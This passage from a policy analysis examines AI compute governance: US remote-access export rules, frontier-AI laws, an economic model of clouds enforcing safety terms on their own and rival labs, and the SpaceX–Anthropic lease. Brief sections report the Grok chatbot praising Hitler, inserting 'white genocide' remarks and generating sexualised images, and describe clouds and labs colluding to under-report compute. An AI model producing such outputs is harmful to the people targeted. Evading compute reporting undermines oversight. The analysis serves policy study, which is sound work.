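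The rule can apply to customers far too small to train a frontier model. Over 90 days at 34% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, one-fiftieth of the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047.

#### Which customers count

The licence requirement depends on where the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. The requirement applies to headquarters in Macau and the countries in Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. Law firms count the list differently. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts it at 22 countries, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24.

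Lawyers also disagree about customers with Chinese owners but a headquarters elsewhere. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) applies the rule to any company that people or entities in a listed country own or control. The operative wording that National Law Review quotes covers only headquarters and ultimate parents. Ownership and control appear in a note on the checks suppliers must make. The note may still affect which customers the rule covers, since Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may be treating a controlling company as a parent. Under the quoted wording, though, a minority Chinese shareholding would be a reason to investigate a customer but wouldn't by itself require a licence.

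The rule also covers work that a customer does for someone else. According to BIS's preamble, this includes a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a company from a listed country, takes part in that training or supplies the company with models. A European developer that rented 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese carmaker could therefore trigger the licence requirement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may have to renegotiate contracts to learn whom their customers serve.

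#### What suppliers must ask

The rule gives suppliers of chips and servers a reason to investigate the data centres that buy them. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The supplier obtains information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and keeps it for BIS.
2. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers.
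3. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, or can't, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. Otherwise BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use and therefore needs a licence.
4. If the supplier ships without a licence, it must warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use would require one.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. Under the presumption, a data centre that won't answer may also lose its supply of chips. A cloud could write a similar safety term that treats a developer's refusal to provide an evaluation report as a reason to withhold capacity.

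The obligations continue after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer, even if the chips never move. The data centre's operator then needs the licence, whether or not it took part in the original purchase. According to WilmerHale, the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies, so Amazon's sites in Europe and Asia must comply too.

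BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so a cloud can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work across several sites that operate as a single system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it less clear whether BIS would add up the compute of separate customers. For example, two unrelated Chinese companies that each rented 400 H100s would pass the threshold only if BIS combined their totals.

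#### The transition and the older control

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume of compute power" to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An application still pending then isn't enough. BIS doesn't define "significant", although WilmerHale thinks it probably means the same 12 million units. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive.

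BIS also reinterpreted a 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS says the phrase has always covered a remote customer who uses more than half of a data centre's compute, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review objects that the reinterpretation effectively makes the ban retroactive. Under this reading, a cloud rental could break the rules without reaching the new 12-million threshold.

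#### Data centres inside the United States

Law-firm summaries differ on how far the rule extends. Katten says it covers a data centre "anywhere in the world", and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) uses almost the same words. WilmerHale says it covers only exports to foreign countries.

The regulation's wording supports WilmerHale's reading. The new section, § 744.24, restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, and the export regulations define such transfers as taking place within a foreign country. The note on suppliers' checks refers to a "foreign data center", and the preamble refers to "data centers outside of the United States". National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover compute rented from a facility inside the United States. "Worldwide" describes the possible destinations of an export, so it doesn't extend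 the rule to a chip that stays in Texas.

As a result, a Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s would trigger the rule if the chips were in Malaysia but not if they were in Texas, though other laws might still apply. The House and Senate have considered a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, but it hasn't become law. Because BIS had supported that bill, WilmerHale questions whether the agency has statutory authority for every part of its rule.

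#### What the rule leaves out

The licence test does not depend on whether a model is safe. A developer with no connection to a listed country can rent any amount of compute without testing its models or protecting its weights. A Chinese company that tested its models thoroughly would still need a licence above the threshold, though BIS reviews applications case by case and could consider the company's conduct.

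One exception to the licence requirement depends on what the customer's software does. Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, is exempt as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or other new content don't qualify. To tell the two apart, the supplier would rely largely on what the customer discloses.

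BIS also removed a control that was closer to a safety term. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models and took account of the security requirements that chip recipients had accepted. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it repealed most of it, including the control on weights.

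The new rule may lead clouds to adopt contract terms that they could later use to enforce safety. Katten recommends that data centres ask customers whether they will train models, track the compute assigned to each customer group, and reserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate a contract. A cloud would need much the same powers to enforce a safety term. The rule also gives competing foreign data centres a common reason to adopt these terms, since each may need American chips.

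### Where the safety duties fall

The EU AI Act places the duties for a model on its "provider", meaning the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to the most capable ones, which by default include any trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A developer that rents its compute can't meet this last requirement alone, so it has to obtain security commitments from its cloud company.

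California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, also applies to developers. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally, and how it secures unreleased weights. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's frontier AI law also place safety duties on developers.

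These laws could make uniform terms easier for clouds to write, because a cloud could require every large developer to show that it had published the framework California requires instead of inventing its own standard. A developer that broke the law would then risk losing access to compute, in addition to a state fine of up to $1 million per violation. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on compute, but losing access to that compute could stop its work.

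The table shows which of these measures apply when a cloud uses its own machines to train its own models.

| Measure | Who must act | Does it cover a cloud's own lab? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 identification proposal (never in force under Biden) | American clouds and their foreign resellers | No, it concerned foreign customers |
| SB 1047's cluster duties (vetoed) | Operators of very large clusters | No, they concerned customers; the bill's separate duties on developers would have applied |
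| Remote access rule of November 2026 | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Not on safety; it could apply if the lab's parent has its headquarters in a listed country |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Yes, once the company puts a model on the market |
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Developers | Yes, if the company meets the law's definition of a developer |

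The remote access rule might apply to an American cloud's own lab if the lab served a model to a Chinese company from a foreign data centre. BIS's explanation describes a "customer" that supplies models to such a company, which fits an outside developer renting chips better than a division of the cloud itself. But the regulation's broader phrase, access "to or for" a company from a listed country, might cover both.

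Google DeepMind therefore has safety duties as a developer whether it trains in Google's data centres or someone else's. None of these measures requires Google's cloud business to check that DeepMind has met those duties, or to check Anthropic, which rents from Google. If Google wrote a safety condition into Anthropic's contract, no law would require it to apply the same condition to DeepMind. Heim and colleagues' proposal to regulate compute that a company supplies to itself would address that gap, but none of these measures includes it.

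## How owning a lab changes a cloud's reasons to enforce

No safety law now makes a cloud check on its own lab or its outside customers, so a cloud will enforce a safety term only if it expects to gain from enforcing it. A cloud that owns part of a lab loses more by delaying that lab than a cloud with no stake would, and it may profit by delaying one of the lab's competitors.

### A simple model of enforcement

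Suppose a developer hasn't met a safety term and the cloud must decide whether to withhold compute. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that the developer can't rent compute elsewhere and that withholding it prevents the harm. Expected harm is the loss from an accident multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 300 counts as 30.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
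|---|---|---|
| m | Profit margin the cloud loses by withholding the compute | 20 |
| V | Profit the developer loses | 100 |
| H | Expected harm the cloud avoids, such as lawsuits or a damaged reputation | 10 or 30 |
| D | Expected harm the developer avoids | 40 or 140 |
| s | Share of the developer that the cloud owns | 0.5 |
| d | Fraction of a rival's lost profit that moves to the cloud's own lab | 0.3 |
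| t | Share of its own lab that the cloud owns | 0.5 |

An unaffiliated cloud compares only its own harm with its own margin. It enforces against any developer if:

**H > m**

An integrated cloud dealing with its own lab also bears a share of the lab's lost profit and gains a share of the harm the lab avoids. It enforces if:

**H + sD > m + sV**

If the developer is a rival, the integrated cloud owns none of it, but some of the rival's customers switch to the cloud's own lab. It enforces if:

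**H + tdV > m**

The next table applies the three rules. The first number in each cell is what the cloud gains by enforcing, and the second is what it loses.

| Expected harms | Unaffiliated cloud, any developer | Integrated cloud, own lab | Integrated cloud, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 30, D = 40 | 30 against 20: enforces | 50 against 70: doesn't | 45 against 20: enforces |
| H = 10, D = 40 | 10 against 20: doesn't | 30 against 70: doesn't | 25 against 20: enforces |
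| H = 10, D = 140 | 10 against 20: doesn't | 80 against 70: enforces | 25 against 20: enforces |

When H is 30 and D is 40, the integrated cloud spares its own lab but punishes the rival for the same breach, while the unaffiliated cloud punishes both. Advocates of separation would hope for this outcome. When H falls to 10, the unaffiliated cloud still treats the labs equally, but only by punishing neither, while the integrated cloud would at least stop the rival.

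Separation sets s and t to zero, so the cloud compares H with m for every customer. This makes enforcement equal, but not necessarily strict. A separated cloud with a large margin and little to fear from an accident would be equally lax with every customer.

The rule for the cloud's own lab can also be written as H > m + s(V − D). Ownership therefore makes the cloud more lenient toward its lab only if V is greater than D, which is also when the lab would rather break the term than comply. With D at 40, the integrated cloud acts against its own lab only once H passes 50, but against a rival once H passes 5. An unaffiliated cloud acts against either once H passes 20.

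When D is 140, the lab would lose more from an accident than it gains by skipping the term, so a lab that judged the risk correctly would comply without being forced. The integrated cloud's strictness helps only if the lab's managers underestimate the danger or expect someone else to bear the loss. That could easily happen in a race between companies, but the advantage is narrower than it looks in the table.

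A larger stake also raises the level H must pass before the cloud acts. With D at 40, H would have to pass 80 if the cloud owned the whole lab, as Google owns DeepMind, but only about 29 if it held a 14.7% stake, like the one Amazon would hold in Anthropic after the share sale. A fee on the developer's sales also adds to what the cloud loses by enforcing but, unlike a stake, doesn't make the cloud share the developer's losses from an accident.

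A cloud may partly own a developer that also competes with the cloud's own lab. Google would hold 13.7% of Anthropic and owns all of DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. If the other numbers stay the same, Google's stake in Anthropic raises by about 8 the level of H at which Google would withhold compute, and the profit DeepMind would gain lowers that level by 30. This puts the threshold slightly below zero, so in this example Google would gain by withholding compute from Anthropic even if it expected no harm. A financial tie between a cloud and a lab therefore doesn't by itself show whether the cloud will be more or less willing to enforce its terms against that lab.

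None of these rules includes harm to the public. When H is 30 and D is 40, enforcing against an independent developer costs the two companies 120 and saves them 70. If no other developer picks up the lost business, society gains only if enforcement prevents more than 50 of harm to other people. A cloud could therefore be wrong to enforce strictly, or could be ignoring a large danger to people who have no contract with it when it is lenient.

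### What a cloud has to lose

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines liability for private parties who can disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Accountants and lawyers, for example, can be held responsible for frauds that their clients commit. Such parties are usually neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries, so they may have little reason to intervene unless the law gives them one. A cloud without its own lab is in a similar position because it can withhold the compute that a developer needs to train a frontier model.

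In the model, liability raises H. Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers* proposes a modified form of strict liability for gatekeepers, partly to avoid the problems of current rules that depend on whether the gatekeeper was diligent. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the gatekeeper was careless. Suppose a similar rule for clouds raised H from 10 to 30. The unaffiliated cloud would go from enforcing against nobody to enforcing against everybody. With D at 40, the integrated cloud would still spare its own lab unless the law raised H above 50. In this example, liability and separation therefore work better together than either does alone.

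Liability also has a drawback, which *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) analyses. It gives a gatekeeper a reason to monitor its clients, but the gatekeeper also raises its prices to cover the risk, and the higher prices may drive away only the law-abiding clients. Suppose a cloud charged every developer 10 more. A careful developer would leave if it could get the same capacity elsewhere for 5 more than the old price, but a careless developer would stay if it saved 20 at this cloud by skipping tests that other clouds require. The cloud can avoid this problem if it can tell the two apart and refuse the careless one, but it would depend heavily on outside evaluations and audits to do so.

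A gatekeeper may also avoid learning about a client's wrongdoing. If the law punishes only gatekeepers who knew, a cloud can reduce H by collecting less information. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal to counter this "head-in-the-sand" approach. Gatekeepers would have to act earlier, under a standard that is harder to evade, and report to a single regulator that could call on further expertise. The proposal also addresses the danger that gatekeepers with strong bonds to their clients will go along with wrongdoing. Such bonds can form without any shareholding, so selling a stake in a lab wouldn't necessarily remove them.

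### Why a cloud might be too strict with rivals

Most of the literature on the rule for rivals is about telephone companies. Economides (1998), in *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist*, studied a company that is the only supplier of something its competitors need and also sells to consumers through its own subsidiary. His leading example is AT&T before its break-up in 1984, when the long-distance company MCI had to buy connections to local telephones from AT&T, its main competitor. Economides asked whether such a supplier would gain by worsening its service to rivals, for instance through delays or poor connections, even though it earns nothing directly from doing so.

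His formulas can be applied to an imaginary cloud that owns one lab and sells compute to one rival lab. The cloud spends 10 to supply each unit of compute and charges everyone 25 for it. Each unit of compute produces one unit of AI service, and there are no other costs. If the two labs together sell Q units, the price of the service is 100 − Q. Each lab chooses how much to sell, given what the other sells.

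| Extra cost the cloud imposes | Price of the service | Own lab's sales | Rival's sales | Profit of cloud and own lab | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 | 20 | 1,525 | 400 |
| 15 on the rival only | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1,750 | 100 |
| 30 on the rival only | 55 | 45 | 0 | 2,025 | 0 |
| 15 on both labs | 55 | 30 | 15 | 1,125 | 225 |

An extra cost of 15 halves the rival's sales, and the cloud loses 150 in margin on compute. But its own lab now sells more units at a higher price, which brings in 375. The cloud gains 225 overall, and would gain more by driving the rival out altogether. It gains because one more unit sold by the rival earns the cloud a margin of 15 but lowers the price by 1 on each of the 35 units its own lab sells. Economides proves that the same holds for a wide range of demand conditions. When demand is a straight line, as it is here, the result holds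 even if the supplier's subsidiary is less efficient than its rivals.

A safety term can work like this extra cost. An integrated cloud could ask a rival for one more audit, take longer to approve its paperwork or suspend its account over a minor breach. In the enforcement model, the cloud gains from doing this even without a safety reason whenever tdV is greater than m. If it owned half of its lab, it would gain 15 and lose 20, so it would need some real harm to justify acting. If it owned the whole lab, it would gain 30 and lose 20, so it would benefit from acting even if the rival had done no harm.

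In the last row of the table, a cost that falls equally on both labs reduces the cloud's combined profit from 1,525 to 1,125. Economides finds that a supplier has no incentive to impose such a cost. An integrated cloud therefore has a reason to create burdens for rival labs, but no commercial reason to voluntarily adopt a costly safety term that also binds its own lab. It might still adopt one to avoid an accident or to satisfy a regulator.

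*Self-Sabotage* (Sappington and Weisman, 2005) qualifies this result by identifying conditions under which an integrated supplier profits from raising its own upstream costs or lowering its quality, even though the higher cost falls equally on its rivals and its own unit. Identical terms can therefore still serve the owner's interests. For example, a cloud might require every developer to buy an expensive security system that its own lab already has, and comparing the wording of the contracts wouldn't reveal the lab's advantage.

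A regulator looking only at prices would also miss the problem. Economides considers "imputation", a rule that forbids the subsidiary from charging consumers less than the input price plus its other costs. In the example, that minimum is 25. When the cloud adds 30 to the rival's costs, the service sells for 55, far above the minimum, and the rival still has to leave the market. To detect this, a regulator would have to know about the delays and extra audits and how much they add to the rival's costs.

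#### How far the telephone results carry over

Economides assumes a single supplier. Three clouds share about two thirds of the market, and Anthropic rents from all three, so a developer mistreated by one cloud could use another. His result also depends on labs competing by choosing quantities (Cournot competition). Mandy and Sappington (2007), in *Incentives for sabotage in vertically related industries*, compare this with competing by setting prices (Bertrand competition). They find that raising a rival's costs is typically profitable under both. Making the rival's product less attractive to customers is often profitable under Cournot competition but not under Bertrand, perhaps because the rival responds by cutting its price. By this reasoning, a cloud is more likely to treat a rival unfairly through burdensome paperwork, which raises the rival's costs, than through a condition that makes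 its model less useful.

Telephone regulators also often fixed the price that a supplier could charge. In *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage*, Beard, Kaserman and Mayo (2001) find that a dominant supplier has a reason to buy a downstream business with or without such a limit, but that its incentive to sabotage rivals depends more on circumstances. A supplier that is free to set its prices can often profit by charging rivals more, whereas delaying them brings in no money from them. No regulator fixes cloud prices, so the telephone models may overstate the danger.

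The size of the margin also affects a cloud's reasons to enforce. *Pricing to preclude sabotage in regulated industries* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2017) derives the best regulated prices for an integrated supplier that faces a new entrant. Those prices give the supplier a fairly high margin on sales to the entrant and a low one on its own retail sales, which removes its reason to raise the entrant's costs. A high margin can also discourage a cloud from enforcing safety terms. If m rose from 20 to 40 in the enforcement model, the integrated cloud would have less reason to harass rivals, but an unaffiliated cloud with H at 30 would stop enforcing.

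#### Separation as the answer to a conflict of interest

Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, argues that the better remedy is to remove the conflict of interest. A platform that sells its own products competes with businesses that depend on it, and she argues that it can exploit this position to entrench its dominance and stifle innovation. She says remedies that stop short of separation generally fail to address the source of the problem and demand too much of supervisors. A supervisor of safety terms would have to decide whether each suspension was a response to real danger or an attack on a competitor, while knowing much less about the case than the cloud did.

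Khan is concerned mainly with platforms that treat rivals badly or copy their products, but with safety terms, a cloud might also be too lenient with its own lab. Waiving a test saves that lab money, just as an extra test costs a rival money, but the rival may never find out about the waiver. Mistreated customers have a reason to complain, while favoured treatment is likely to go unreported unless an employee of the lab speaks up. Regulators might therefore hear a lot about excessive strictness and almost nothing about excessive leniency.

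### Collusion between a cloud and a lab

If a government used clouds to monitor developers, a cloud could go beyond waiving a term and help hide the breach. Heim and colleagues warn that when a cloud and a developer are the same company or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress in AI. For example, a cloud might understate how many chips its partner used so that a training run appeared to fall below a legal threshold.

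In the model, collusion could also happen without ownership. With H at 30 and D at 40, an unaffiliated cloud gains 10 by enforcing. The developer gains 60 if the cloud does not enforce, because it keeps a profit of 100 and accepts an expected harm of 40. Any payment between 10 and 60 would leave both better off, and the cloud would then behave as if it owned the whole developer. An integrated cloud would not need a payment from its own lab, but a rival developer would have to pay it at least 25, because the cloud would be giving up the extra business its lab gains from enforcement against the rival.

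Ownership thus makes collusion easier to arrange and hide, but a separate cloud and developer could still collude. Ramzanali reports that the largest clouds offer private, customised discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. A developer could pay the cloud by accepting a smaller discount or making a larger commitment, and outsiders would see an ordinary commercial contract. Still, two independent companies would have to negotiate the deal, so more people would know about it and it might leave records for an investigator to find.

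Heim and colleagues recommend more outside scrutiny and reporting where a cloud and a developer have close ties, and suggest that a whistleblower scheme could help uncover violations. In the longer term, they foresee rules that require clouds to be sufficiently independent of their customers. A cloud that broke these rules could lose its operating licence or its access to advanced chips. They also suggest limiting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude, possibly through antitrust law, but do not call for a break-up. Apart from the limits on partnerships, these measures would also help with a cloud that owns no lab but has accepted a payment.

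### The case for keeping clouds and labs together

A cloud provider that owns a lab may know far more about that lab than an outside provider could. An outside provider doesn't read its customers' code or data, so it can't confirm which tests a developer ran. A provider that owns the lab can ask its own researchers for the results and, if it doubts them, send someone to repeat the tests.

Suppose the model also accounts for detection, and an unaffiliated cloud notices only one breach in four. If H is 60 and D is 40, it enforces whenever it notices, so it stops a quarter of the breaches. An integrated cloud that sees everything its lab does stops all of them, because it gains 80 from enforcing and loses 70. When H is between 20 and 50, the integrated cloud would still see every breach at its lab but would allow it, so the unaffiliated cloud's partial enforcement would be better. In this example,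 integration stops more breaches when the cloud itself has a lot to lose, but separation is better when the danger to the cloud is moderate.

A parent also has more ways to intervene. It can postpone a release, replace a manager or assign more staff to testing, even before the lab has broken any term. An outside cloud mostly has to act by restricting compute, although it can withhold some capacity without ending the contract. Cheaper interventions make both kinds of cloud more likely to enforce. If an unaffiliated cloud could correct a breach with a short suspension that cost it 4 instead of 20, it would act even when H was only 10.

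Finally, the parent may have more to lose than an outside cloud. An accident at Google DeepMind could damage Google's search, advertising and cloud businesses. A company that only rents out chips might plausibly tell its customers that it had nothing to do with the model. If H were 90 for a parent that owned its whole lab and 10 for the outside cloud, with D at 40, the parent would enforce against its own lab (130 against 120) and the outside cloud would not enforce against anyone.

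The strength of this argument depends partly on the law. Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested, so a parent might hope that its subsidiary and the victims would bear the largest losses. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* disputes the common belief that companies can escape responsibility for others by outsourcing work or creating subsidiaries. It points out that American law already requires large companies to regulate third parties in areas such as environmental protection, employment and consumer protection, and holds them liable when they fail to. If courts or legislatures extended that approach to AI, H would rise for parents, and perhaps for outside clouds too.

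*On the Merits of Vertical Divestiture* (Sappington, 2006) compares the savings from running two businesses together with the damage from sabotage. In its model, a separated supplier has no financial reason to sabotage anyone, while an integrated one does as much as it can without being caught. The paper shows that integration isn't always better for consumers, even when the savings are large and the possible sabotage is small.

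Suppose two rivals could serve a customer at costs of 20 and 21, while integration lowers a third company's cost from 30 to 25. The integrated company can also add 2 to each rival's cost without being detected. In price competition, the seller with the lowest cost wins by charging just under the next-lowest cost, so consumers pay about 23. If the integrated company were split, the saving and the sabotage would both disappear, and consumers would pay about 21. The saving is larger than the cost added by sabotage, but consumers don't benefit from it because a rival's cost sets the price. A parent company's knowledge of its lab could similarly go to waste if the parent learned about a danger and did nothing.

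The benefits of integration also depend on control. Google can order DeepMind to run more tests, but neither Google nor Amazon can use its non-voting shares to make Anthropic do so. Minority stakes like these lack most of the benefits of integration, yet they still give the cloud provider a financial reason to be lenient, though a weaker one than full ownership would.

Even a parent company with full control faces a trade-off if it sets up a firewall between its cloud staff and its lab. The firewall would restrain the lab's managers, but it would also stop the cloud's safety reviewers from learning what the lab's researchers know. The company could address this by letting information flow from the lab to the reviewers but not back, and by having the reviewers report to someone outside both businesses.

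## How infrastructure owners have applied rules to themselves and to rivals

An owner that holds a rival to stricter rules than its own business may be demanding too much of the rival or too little of itself. Suppose a model's risks justify five days of testing. A cloud provider that requires five days from its own lab and eight from a rival is too strict with the rival, while one that requires two days from its own lab and five from the rival is too lenient with its own lab. The gap is three days in both cases, so a regulator can't tell which problem it is seeing without an independent view of how much testing the model needs.

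Under the enforcement model, an integrated cloud could have reasons to do both. It is hard to tell whether clouds do either, because no published study appears to have compared the safety terms that one cloud applies to different labs. The evidence on AI clouds consists of a few incidents. Telephone companies and app stores are better documented because regulators and courts have investigated them for years.

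### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It then owned both a frontier developer and the Colossus data centres in Memphis, where xAI trained its Grok models. On 12 February Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1.

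Anthropic got over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity at the site, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. SpaceX had spare chips because Grok had attracted fewer users than Musk had built capacity for, and xAI had moved its training to the newer Colossus 2.

Musk described the lease as depending on safety in posts on X, which *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that he agreed to the lease after they impressed him. He added that SpaceX would supply compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps", and that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

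Taken at face value, this is a safety term with a check before the lease and a condition during it, but it is very vague. Hajdari, in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'*, points out that Musk stated no threshold for harm, so the decision could be his alone. Musk runs both the cloud and a competing lab, and SpaceX warns investors in its prospectus that he can decide any matter put to a shareholder vote. Gene Munster, an investor interviewed in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), thought the wording mattered less than "who's running the provision".

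#### Whether the contract contains the condition

The condition was missing from the companies' press release, and neither Roytburg nor Hajdari could confirm that it was in the contract, which SpaceX has not published. On 29 May the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter comparing the two companies' filings, quotes the reply. SpaceX argued that it didn't have to file an ordinary commercial contract unless its business was "substantially dependent" on it. It said that either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", and that other customers would readily take the chips.

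The public therefore knows the lease only through summaries. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from both companies' filings cover price, capacity, duration and notice, but include no harm condition. This is some evidence that the lease has none, because a right to take back so much of Anthropic's computing capacity at any moment would interest anyone buying Anthropic's shares, and securities law obliges companies to disclose important facts. But the first SpaceX prospectus left out the lease's guaranteed initial period. Campbell's *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* recounts that SpaceX added it only after Musk had posted about it.

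#### The exit terms

The filings contain a right to end the lease, and the terms of that right changed several times. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) summarises the original prospectus. NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) quotes Musk's own version, which he posted eight days later. Malik's *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (2026) covers the amended prospectus of June. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports the latest terms, from Anthropic's own prospectus.

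| Date in 2026 | Who described the terms | When either side may give 90 days' notice | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's prospectus, per Bloomberg | No initial period mentioned | $1.25 billion |
| 28 May | Musk on X, per NDTV | After 180 days | Not stated |
| 1 June | SpaceX's amended prospectus, per Malik | After three months | $1.25 billion |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus, per Infobae | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other | About $3.1 billion at full capacity |

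Musk's version and the June prospectus may describe the same deal. Three months without notice followed by 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days, although Musk said the notice period comes after the 180 days. By October the companies had expanded the lease and postponed the first possible exit to spring 2027. Anthropic's total spending could reach $120.5 billion by 2029 if neither side leaves. Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice by mid-November.

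Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can end Anthropic's lease on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so it would need a harm condition only to act sooner or faster. Musk has also named a commercial reason for ending the lease. He warned that SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. If SpaceX gave notice after an accident involving Claude, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was protecting the public, freeing chips for Grok or weakening a competitor.

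Anthropic has firmer contracts with the clouds that own part of it than with SpaceX. Infobae, citing the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, reports that Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side fails to correct a serious breach. Under such a contract, a cloud could cancel over safety only if the text made unsafe conduct a serious breach, and Anthropic would first have a chance to fix the problem. A developer would probably prefer this to depending on Musk's opinion of it. The difference isn't evidence of favouritism on safety, because the same clause commits Anthropic to paying, in some cases for a decade, and SpaceX had its own reasons for wanting a short lease.

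#### Other users of the same machines

SpaceX also rents chips to Google, which allows a limited comparison between two of xAI's rivals. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an agreement of 5 June for about 110,000 chips at $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029. Google can leave or take fewer chips if SpaceX delivers late, and the right to cancel on 90 days' notice begins only after 31 December 2026. The published terms include no harm condition for Google either. Musk's post referred to "AI companies" in general, so he may have meant the condition to cover every outside customer.

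SpaceX doesn't appear to have announced an equivalent condition for Grok. Grok had a serious safety failure in early 2026, when it produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, as well as images of minors. Hajdari reports that regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States opened investigations. The images appeared before SpaceX bought xAI, so the episode is limited evidence of how SpaceX behaves as a cloud provider. xAI restricted the image feature without any compute provider telling it to. But a few months later Musk publicly threatened to withhold compute from a rival if its AI harmed humanity, and SpaceX kept using Colossus 2 to train the next version of Grok.

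Musk could order xAI to stop a training run without a contract, so the lack of a written condition for Grok doesn't by itself show leniency. The lease shows that an integrated cloud will rent to a direct competitor on a very large scale, and that its owner will claim a right to judge the competitor's safety. SpaceX has never used that claimed right, so nobody knows whether it would hold Grok to the same standard.

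### Microsoft, Grok 4 and OpenAI's models

Microsoft sells other companies' models through Azure AI Foundry, a service on its cloud. It holds a large stake in OpenAI, and in 2025 it also began selling models from xAI, an OpenAI competitor. Microsoft's treatment of the two labs is closer to a comparison of labs on one cloud than the SpaceX lease is, but it concerns the sale of finished models, not whether either lab could train them.

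Microsoft added Grok 3 to the service on 19 May 2025, days after the version of Grok on X began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

Microsoft was more careful with Grok 4. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, and xAI released Grok 4 the next day. Tom Warren of The Verge reported that Microsoft spent July red-teaming the model, or trying to provoke harmful answers, and then offered it privately to a few customers. Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available on 29 September, 82 days after xAI's release, with its content filters on by default.

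OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Microsoft added it to Azure, its Copilot assistant and GitHub's programming tools the same day.

It would be easy to read this as an integrated cloud delaying a rival and waving its partner through. Several facts count against that reading:

- Microsoft had also red-teamed GPT-5, and said that the model had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. Partners often get a model before its release, so a launch on the same day doesn't mean that Microsoft skipped or shortened the tests.
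- OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's risks and test results, when it released GPT-5. xAI published one for Grok 4 only in August, more than a month after the release.
- Grok had just failed in public in a way that any cloud selling to large companies would worry about.
- Microsoft's default content filters applied to OpenAI's models on Azure too.

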